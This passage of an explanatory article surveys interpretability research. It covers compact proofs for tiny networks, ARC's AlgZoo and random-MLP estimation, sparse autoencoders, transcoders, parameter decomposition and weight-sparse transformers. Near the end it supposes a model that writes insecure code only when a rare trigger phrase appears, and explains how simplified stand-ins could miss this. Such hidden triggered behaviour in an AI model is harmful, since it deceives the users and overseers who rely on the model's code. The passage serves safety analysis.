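| Brute force | None | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Separate paths; order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | One pattern describes nearly all of the attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
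| Sub-cubic, cheapest checks of attention and direct path | The same, with looser limits on the remaining errors | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The last two proofs take less computation for some parts of the network, but the totals hardly change. Gross and colleagues found no way to check the copying step with little computation, and in a network this small, that check keeps the total from falling much further.

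If a proof guarantees 70% accuracy, the network may still get the other 30% of sequences right. The proof fails to rule out mistakes on them because it combines worst cases that may never occur together.

Proving a strong guarantee depends partly on avoiding impossible combinations. Suppose two parts of a network both depend on the largest number. The first contributes 0 if that number is 20 and 10 if it is 40. The second contributes 10 if it is 20 and 0 if it is 40, give or take 1. The total can't be lower than 9. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives −1, because it assumes that the largest number is 20 and 40 at the same time. The solution is to add the second part's average for each largest number to the first part, and only then subtract 1 for the worst case. Without this step, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

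Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained, meaning they have to be read off from the network. Brute force leaves about a billion, or 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the proof with simplified attention about 4,000. Shorter proofs generally left fewer numbers unexplained, which supports the idea that finding a short proof takes understanding. People had to know how the network worked to construct such a proof, although a computer can check it without any understanding.

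### Why leftover noise is hard to prove harmless

Simplifying the attention scores reveals the main obstacle. The scores form a 64 × 64 table, with one entry for each pair of a last number and a number that receives attention. A single pattern, about 600 times as strong as the next, describes almost the whole table. This pattern is little more than a tendency for larger numbers to get more attention.

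The table is the product of four matrices. Multiplying them shows that almost nothing is left after removing the main pattern, but a shorter proof is supposed to avoid that multiplication. The alternative is to simplify each matrix separately and work out the largest combined error the four simplifications could cause. Gross and colleagues found that this worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless.

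Sums of random numbers behave similarly. If 1,024 errors of size 1 have random signs, the total is typically about 32 because most of them cancel, but it is 1,024 if the signs are all the same. Someone who knows only the size of the errors has to allow for a total of 1,024, and the gap between the typical total and the largest possible one can grow with every further multiplication.

The leftovers look like noise, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why noise doesn't build up from one layer to the next. If so, a short explanation may be correct even if it has no short proof. The network's method would then be simpler than the length of the best proof suggests.

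More faithful explanations gave better guarantees. Among proofs that simplify attention, networks whose attention scores were closer to a single pattern tended to have higher guarantees, even when the proofs were equally long. In one group of proofs, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

The networks in this study have one layer and perform a simple task. Gross and colleagues say they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs. For larger networks, they suggest giving up certainty and assuming that errors behave as they typically do. ARC's heuristic explanations make the same kind of assumption about anything in which nobody has found structure.

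### The 432-weight network that nobody fully understands

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a small set of internal units after each.

The smallest network ARC analysed has two units and 10 weights, and it finds the second-largest of two numbers. In an idealised version that ARC built by hand, one unit stores the first number if it is positive, and the other stores its size if it is negative. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the units hold 3 and 0 after the first step. After the second step they hold 2 and 0, because the first unit now holds how much larger the second number is. The output layer turns this into scores of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the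 network picks the 3 as the second-largest. The method works for any two different numbers.

The trained network approximates this with less tidy weights and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC showed that the difference between its two scores always has the form

a₀ × (first number) − a₁ × (second number)

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, the answer is right as long as the correct one of the two coefficients is larger. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal, and they match to about 1 part in 2,000. The small mismatch predicts the network's error rate, which would otherwise take tens of thousands of runs to estimate as accurately.

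Under surprise accounting, this explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and relative sizes of the weights, 4 for the first four regions and 22 for the two near-matches. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding, because training probably had to produce those near-matches too.

But the method effectively checks every region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. The next network reads three numbers, has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries, which let one calculation cover several regions. The resulting estimate of the network's accuracy was about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. It has not reached this point with any larger network.

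ARC could explain only five of the 16 units in a network that has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and gives the right answer 95.3% of the time. One unit roughly tracks the largest number before the most recent one, and another tracks how much the most recent number raised that maximum. The other three help calculate the largest number with one particular number left out.

These last quantities help find the second-largest number. In the list 3, 9, 5, 7, leaving out the 9 gives a maximum of 7, while leaving out any other number gives 9. So the number whose removal lowers the maximum is the largest, and the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC hand-built a network that does this for all ten positions and is right 99% of the time.

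The trained network has only 16 units and ARC's version uses 22, so the two can't work in quite the same way. ARC couldn't match most of the trained units to units in its own version, and most of the 11 units it couldn't explain have strong connections to many others. Its descriptions of the other five are approximate, and it can't yet work out how the errors add up.

Readers have since publicly made partial progress on the problem. One found that a simple formula based on the two largest numbers so far closely fits the activity of four units. Another found that the network is always right when all but the two largest numbers are set to zero, and that its internal activity follows a spiral whose angle gives the position. These findings describe the network's behaviour well, but much of the evidence comes from running it. ARC wants an estimate of the network's accuracy that follows from the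 weights and is at least as efficient as sampling, which it would consider a major breakthrough.

At 32 bits per weight, the whole network takes about 14,000 bits, less than a sixth the size of the lookup table for modular addition, and its task can be stated in one sentence. But neither the weights nor the task explains why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 80% or 99%.

The adding network has more than 500 times as many weights, but people can describe its method with three trigonometric identities. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ARC sets a stricter standard than Nanda and colleagues did. ARC's own hand-built network offers a fairer comparison. It has 726 weights, well over 1.5 times as many as the trained one, but is much easier to understand. One possible reason is that a network with too few units for a tidy solution has to use the same units for several purposes.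 If so, making a network smaller can make it harder to explain.

### Larger networks with random weights

ARC has had more success at estimating the average output of much larger, untrained networks. The main experiment in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* used networks with about 328,000 weights, more than the adding network and over 700 times as many as the network ARC failed on.

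A single unit shows how ARC can estimate a network's average output without running the network. Suppose the unit's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit replaces negative values with 0. Its average output is then exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. In a wide network with random weights, each unit adds up many small contributions, so its input stays close to a bell curve. Besides averages and correlations, the method can track how far values depart from a bell curve, which makes it more accurate.

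Wu and colleagues at ARC prove that, for networks of a fixed depth, the computing time needed to reach a small enough error grows n times more slowly than for sampling, where n is the number of units per layer. The proof covers units whose output is a polynomial function of their input, but the experiments used the more common units that replace negative inputs with 0.

The advantage is greater for rare events, where sampling is weakest. ARC reports that its method, using about as much computation as N runs, sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N with less than 30% error.

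The method can also replace the examples in distillation. Without running the student on individual inputs, ARC's researchers calculated the average distance between its outputs and a random teacher's, and trained the student to reduce it. This worked, but no better than ordinary training.

Depth is still a problem. The paper conjectures that the error is at most proportional to

(L/n)ᴷ

where L is the number of hidden layers and K is how many orders of statistics the method tracks (1 for averages, 2 for correlations, and so on). With 4 layers of 256 units, L/n is 1/64. With 32 layers of the same width it is 1/8, so at K = 3 the limit on the error is 512 times as large.

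ARC's public contest for better methods began its first scored phase with 32-layer networks of that width. AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest, reports in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. *predicting a network without running*, by the contestant jamesrahenry, describes a team's test in which even a perfect version of the standard formula method would have come only about fifth. The organisers chose networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units for the second phase, which is open until 17 October 2026. This brings L/n back to 1/64 and makes methods like ARC's more competitive.

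ARC can beat sampling on some random networks with hundreds of thousands of weights, but not on a trained network with 432 weights. The difficulty comes from how training has arranged the weights, and their number is a poor guide to it. In a wide random network, no particular weight matters much, and a few statistics describe the weights' combined effect. Training can make specific departures from those statistics important, and ARC would need a way to find out which ones to track.

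## Simplified descriptions of large language models

Nobody has explained a large language model as completely as ARC explained its 10-weight network. Researchers instead build incomplete approximations. A distilled student model is usually no easier to interpret than its teacher, so researchers mostly try to simplify a model's internal activity or weights.

### Rewriting activity with a dictionary

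Each layer of a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2. People can rarely interpret a single number, because it can rise for many unrelated reasons. One explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has numbers, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to undo this. It has a dictionary of thousands of features, each of which is a fixed list of 768 numbers. An encoder decides how much of each feature is present, and a decoder adds the features up in those amounts to rebuild the activity:

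x̂ = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is feature i, zᵢ is the amount of it (zero or more), and x̂ should be close to the original activity x.

If training rewarded only accurate rebuilding, the dictionary could trivially succeed with two features for each of the 768 numbers, one for positive values and one for negative. The encoder would copy each number into the matching feature, and the decoder would copy it back. These 1,536 features would rebuild every activity perfectly, but a person reading them would see the same numbers as before.

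Training therefore also penalises the use of features:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Copying uses almost 768 features for every token, so its penalty is high. A dictionary does better if its features match recurring patterns in the activity, because a few features can then rebuild most of that activity. λ determines how much accuracy to give up in order to use fewer features. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 that has 25,000 features, uses about 65 per token, and accounts for 93% of the variation in the activity.

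But rewarding sparsity alone encourages the opposite extreme, a lookup table. A dictionary with a separate feature for every pattern of activity the model produces needs only one feature per token.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use a two-part code to avoid both extremes. One part describes the features in use and the other describes the decoder. For each feature in use, the first part needs B bits for the amount and log₂ D bits to say which of the D features it is. If a token uses L₀ features, its description takes at most about

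L₀ (B + log₂ D) bits

The table compares three descriptions of GPT-2's activity on one token, with 7 bits for each amount.

| Description | Numbers or features in use | Dictionary size | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 768 | None | 5,376 |
| The sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | About 10⁶⁰² | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, which doesn't follow from its formula, but the autoencoder gives the shortest description either way. The comparison favours the autoencoder somewhat, because it loses 7% of the variation while the other two descriptions lose none. On the other hand, the table leaves out the decoder, and a decoder with 10⁶⁰² features couldn't exist, just as Block's conversation machine couldn't.

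To see which dictionary this rule would choose, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with equal reconstruction error. The features looked like dots or fragments in small dictionaries and like whole digits from the training images in the largest. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The researchers did not repeat this selection on a language model.

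Description length also gives a reason to stop adding features. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for French text and one for legal text, and each applies to 10% of tokens. Adding a third feature for French legal text always reduces the average number of features in use per token, because it replaces the other two wherever both apply. If the two topics are unrelated, both apply to 1% of tokens. The average then falls from 0.20 to 0.19, but the number of bits per token needed to say which features are present rises from 0.938 to 0.954. If both apply to 9% of tokens, the number of bits falls to 0.60, so the third feature is worth adding.

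A short description can still be unreadable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a person be able to understand each feature separately and combine the explanations by adding them up. Otherwise, the reader of a 25,000-feature dictionary might have to consider more than 300 million pairs of features. A zip file fails this requirement because its parts mean nothing on their own.

### Lost performance as lost training

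A figure of 93% doesn't show whether the missing 7% affects the model's predictions. To find out, researchers put the rebuilt activity back into the model, run the remaining layers and measure how much worse the predictions become. The increase in loss usually looks small but is hard to judge.

Researchers can interpret the loss of the model with the stand-in by finding the point in the original model's training when its loss was equally high. The share of the total training computation used by then is called the "pretraining compute recovered". A score of 10% means the model with the stand-in predicts text no better than the original did after a tenth of its training.

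*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers replaced the activity of just one layer of GPT-4 with the output of a very large sparse autoencoder, which had 16 million features. The resulting drop in performance was equivalent to losing 90% of the model's training computation.

The measure heavily penalizes small increases in loss because training has diminishing returns. In a small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.72 was equivalent to losing about 18% of the training computation. This heavy penalty is useful if the abilities people most want explained are ones a model acquires late in training, because a stand-in could lack them and still have almost the same loss.

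The measure also compares how well the stand-in and the original model predict text, not whether they make the same predictions. A stand-in could therefore count as recovering 100% of the computation while making different mistakes from the original.

### Replacing parts of the model

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one layer but not how the model computes the next layer from it. To study that step, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) use a cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing*. Transformers alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and blocks called MLPs, which process each token separately. The transcoder predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs, using only a few features at a time. Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives what the researchers call a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers.

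For a small 18-layer language model, the researchers' largest transcoder had 10 million features and used about 88 per token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only cases where the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%. The transcoder's own error was only about 11.5%, but errors build up because each layer receives activity that earlier replacements have changed.

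They also trained transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model. The largest had 30 million features and used 235 per token, yet its error was nearly twice as high, at 21.7%.

When Ameisen and colleagues study a particular prompt, they record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also hold the attention pattern fixed. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

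This perfect match is not evidence that the explanation is right. If the transcoder predicted zero everywhere, the error terms would contain the MLPs' whole output and the match would still be perfect. The relevant measure is how much of the output depends on features and how much on error terms.

To measure this, the researchers draw a graph of how much each feature, word and error term contributes to later steps. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG", and the graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote their initials. On another prompt, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to words without ending at an error term, compared with 37% when each layer had its own transcoder.

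The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%.

Simplifying the graph can also hide a mechanism. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders give a path through seven features that all represent Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merges them into features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But in the graph from separate transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforce each other over several layers, which the merged version can't show. If the same reinforcement happens in the original model, the shorter explanation is less faithful.

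Holding attention fixed also leaves out why the model attends to particular earlier words. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", a model may predict "Sally" by finding what followed "Aunt" before. The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not why the model attended to it.

Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness by changing the activity in both the original model and the corrected replacement and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew with every layer. Replacements with larger dictionaries matched the original's outputs more often but predicted these effects, if anything, slightly less well.

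Researchers can now use the method on other models through an open library. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion weights.

### Splitting the weights into parts

A transcoder is a different kind of network from the one it replaces, so it may do the same job in a different way. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by dividing up the network's own weights. Researchers including Lucius Bushnaq developed early versions in 2025, mostly on toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues, many of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, have since decomposed a complete but small language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

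They write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each part c responds to one pattern in the incoming activity, v_c, and adds another pattern, u_c, to the output. For every token, a second network estimates how important each part is, from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the parts and the estimates to meet four aims:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- As few parts as possible are important for any one token.
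- Weakening or removing any combination of unimportant parts leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part does as little as possible, which training encourages by penalising parts that are important for many tokens.

The third aim is meant to rule out a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues describe how someone could otherwise cheat by inventing, for each training text, a part that gives the right output on that text and labeling it unimportant for all the others. With every other part removed, the part for each text would reproduce the network's output perfectly, but these parts would have nothing to do with how the network works. The cheat fails if unimportant parts may also stay in place, because the parts invented for other texts then interfere. Training therefore weakens unimportant parts at random and also searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

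The finished decomposition has about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 are important for a token. Those 205 parts contain less than 3% as many numbers as the original matrices, so a reader has much less to consider for any one token. The description of the whole network is no shorter, because each part consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix. All 10,000 parts therefore take between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the matrices have about 28 million weights.

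The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts in place.

| Parts in place | Loss | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

These scores are similar to or better than GPT-4's 10%, even though the decomposition covers all four layers' weight matrices instead of one layer's activity. But the comparison is rough because the models are so different. The decomposition also gave better predictions than transcoders for the same small model with the same number of active parts, but it had no clear advantage when Bushnaq and colleagues trained both methods for the same objective.

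A bigger problem is that some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can wreck the output. The difference from the original model's probabilities (D in distillation, but with natural logarithms) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations and 40.2 after 320 steps. A model that gave every token the same probability would score at most 10.8.

Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much of this a good explanation should tolerate. Someone who searches hard enough can align the random noise from unused parts so that it changes the model's answer. The compact proofs of small networks had the same difficulty. Requiring complete robustness could exclude explanations that most people would accept, but without enough robustness, explanations of single texts can't be combined into an explanation of the whole model.

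They also acknowledge that their method finds short descriptions of the weights in use, whereas they want short descriptions of the computation. They call the first "merely a proxy measure" for the second. A reader who knows which 205 parts matter still doesn't know how they combine. The researchers can draw graphs of how strongly the parts influence each other, but nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph alone. In this respect, they have not yet found the equivalent of the principle of the combustion engine that Bushnaq was asking for.

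### Training a model to be simple

Researchers can train a model to be simple from the start instead of simplifying a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero.

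They then tested the models, built at OpenAI, on 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average activity. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One task is to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this in two steps:

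- An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- When the text is about to end, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

The entire circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, with no error term. Removing only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the model relies on it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero ones, far more than in ordinary models.

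A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network bigger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. This is a problem for measuring simplicity in bits, because the bigger network is easier to understand but has a longer description. Specifying the position of a nonzero weight takes about 20 bits if there are a million possible positions and 30 if there are a billion. ARC's hand-built network in *AlgZoo* was also larger than the trained one and easier to explain.

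To apply the method to an existing model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, then translated that change into the existing model. The existing model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test on the ends of lines of code had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

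### Failures on unfamiliar inputs

A simplified model may match the original only on inputs like those used to simplify it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using small transformers that matched brackets or completed code. They simplified one component at a time, for example by keeping only the directions in which its activity varied most. On both tasks, the simplified models matched the originals more closely on familiar data than on new kinds of data.

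For example, suppose a model's activity consists of two independent numbers, x and y, and it answers "yes" if x + 10y is positive. On familiar inputs, both follow bell curves around zero, with standard deviations of 10 for x and 0.1 for y. A stand-in that keeps only x retains 99.99% of the variation in activity and gives the model's answer 97% of the time. If y has a standard deviation of 3 on new inputs, the stand-in agrees with the model only 60% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. A researcher who had seen only the familiar inputs would have had little reason to think y mattered.

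Friedman and colleagues also found simplified models that handled new data better than the originals. These would mislead a researcher too, by making the original seem more reliable than it was.

Their models were small, and a method that works badly on small models may work better on larger ones. But the more recent stand-ins, the cross-layer transcoder and the parameter decomposition, have a related weakness. Both matched their models much less well after researchers altered the internal activity or weights, although this is different from testing them on new text.

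Safety researchers have particular reason to worry about what a simplified stand-in misses, because they often want to know about rare behaviour. A model might act normally on almost every input but write insecure code when a certain phrase appears. If the phrase occurs in one of every million prompts, a stand-in that misses this behaviour can still agree with the model on 99.9999% of them.

Preferring short descriptions makes this worse. Suppose a model does something harmful at one token in a million, and a researcher wants the shortest description of its outputs over 10 million tokens. Listing the ten exceptions takes about 390 bits, since each needs 23 bits for its location and 16 for what the model wrote. Explaining the exceptions by adding one feature to GPT-2's dictionary takes over 6,000 bits, at 8 bits per number. The shortest description therefore lists the harmful outputs without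 explaining them. Most stand-ins don't record exceptions, so they would leave the behaviour out.

But Gao and colleagues found a case where a simplified description predicted failures on unusual inputs. One of their models predicts whether a list should close with one square bracket or two. Its circuit detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers realised that a very long list should dilute the average. With two opening brackets in 10 tokens the average is 0.2, but in 40 tokens it is only 0.05. When they tried long lists on the complete model, it failed to close nested ones properly. They could also make it close a simple list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment beforehand. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

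Friedman and colleagues' simplifications kept whatever varied most, while the bracket circuit described a calculation whose consequences people could work out. That may be why the circuit description held up, though one success is weak evidence. Gao and colleagues also checked the prediction on the original model instead of relying on the simplified one.

### Complete explanations or useful ones

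Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete explanation of a model. In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, in which researchers work towards complete understanding, from "pragmatic" interpretability, in which they judge methods by how well the methods do on safety-related tasks.

The best argument for completeness is that people can't test for a danger they haven't thought of. A partial explanation may be excellent for the chosen task and still omit a mechanism that matters only in other circumstances. Only an explanation that leaves little of the model unexplained can give grounds to say that no such mechanism exists. For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues, who hope to build up from single texts to the whole model, insist that unimportant parts be removable in any combination.

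The best argument for seeking useful descriptions of models rather than complete ones is that complete ones may be unattainable. Gao and colleagues, who would like to understand models fully, admit that capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", much as Lillicrap and Kording suspected. Even if a short description of one of the most capable models exists, finding it would be prohibitively expensive. One option Gao and colleagues suggest is "seeking to understand less". Researchers could train a sparse model to match a capable one only on a narrow range of inputs, such as those involving deception, and use it as part of the evidence that the capable model is safe.

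Testing usefulness, unlike measuring description length, also allows a comparison with methods that involve no understanding. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part of their model that deals with emoticons and edited it by hand so that the model would write "o" after a colon. They then made the same change with LoRA fine-tuning. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit. With only 10, LoRA had fewer side effects on nearby text but more elsewhere. Understanding the part therefore helped here only when examples were scarce, and the researchers say they picked a favourable case.

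Usefulness is a better test of today's methods than completeness, because none of them comes close to completely explaining a capable model. But researchers can't use a stand-in to rule out rare dangers if they have tested it only on ordinary inputs, so success on a chosen task doesn't refute the argument for completeness. The bracket circuit meets both standards on a very small scale, since it explains one narrow behaviour almost completely and correctly predicted when the model would fail. Working out a circuit like that took a researcher about a day, after a program had found the relevant nodes. Gao and colleagues expect that researchers may need automated methods to make sense of larger circuits, and a person would then still have to understand what those methods produced.
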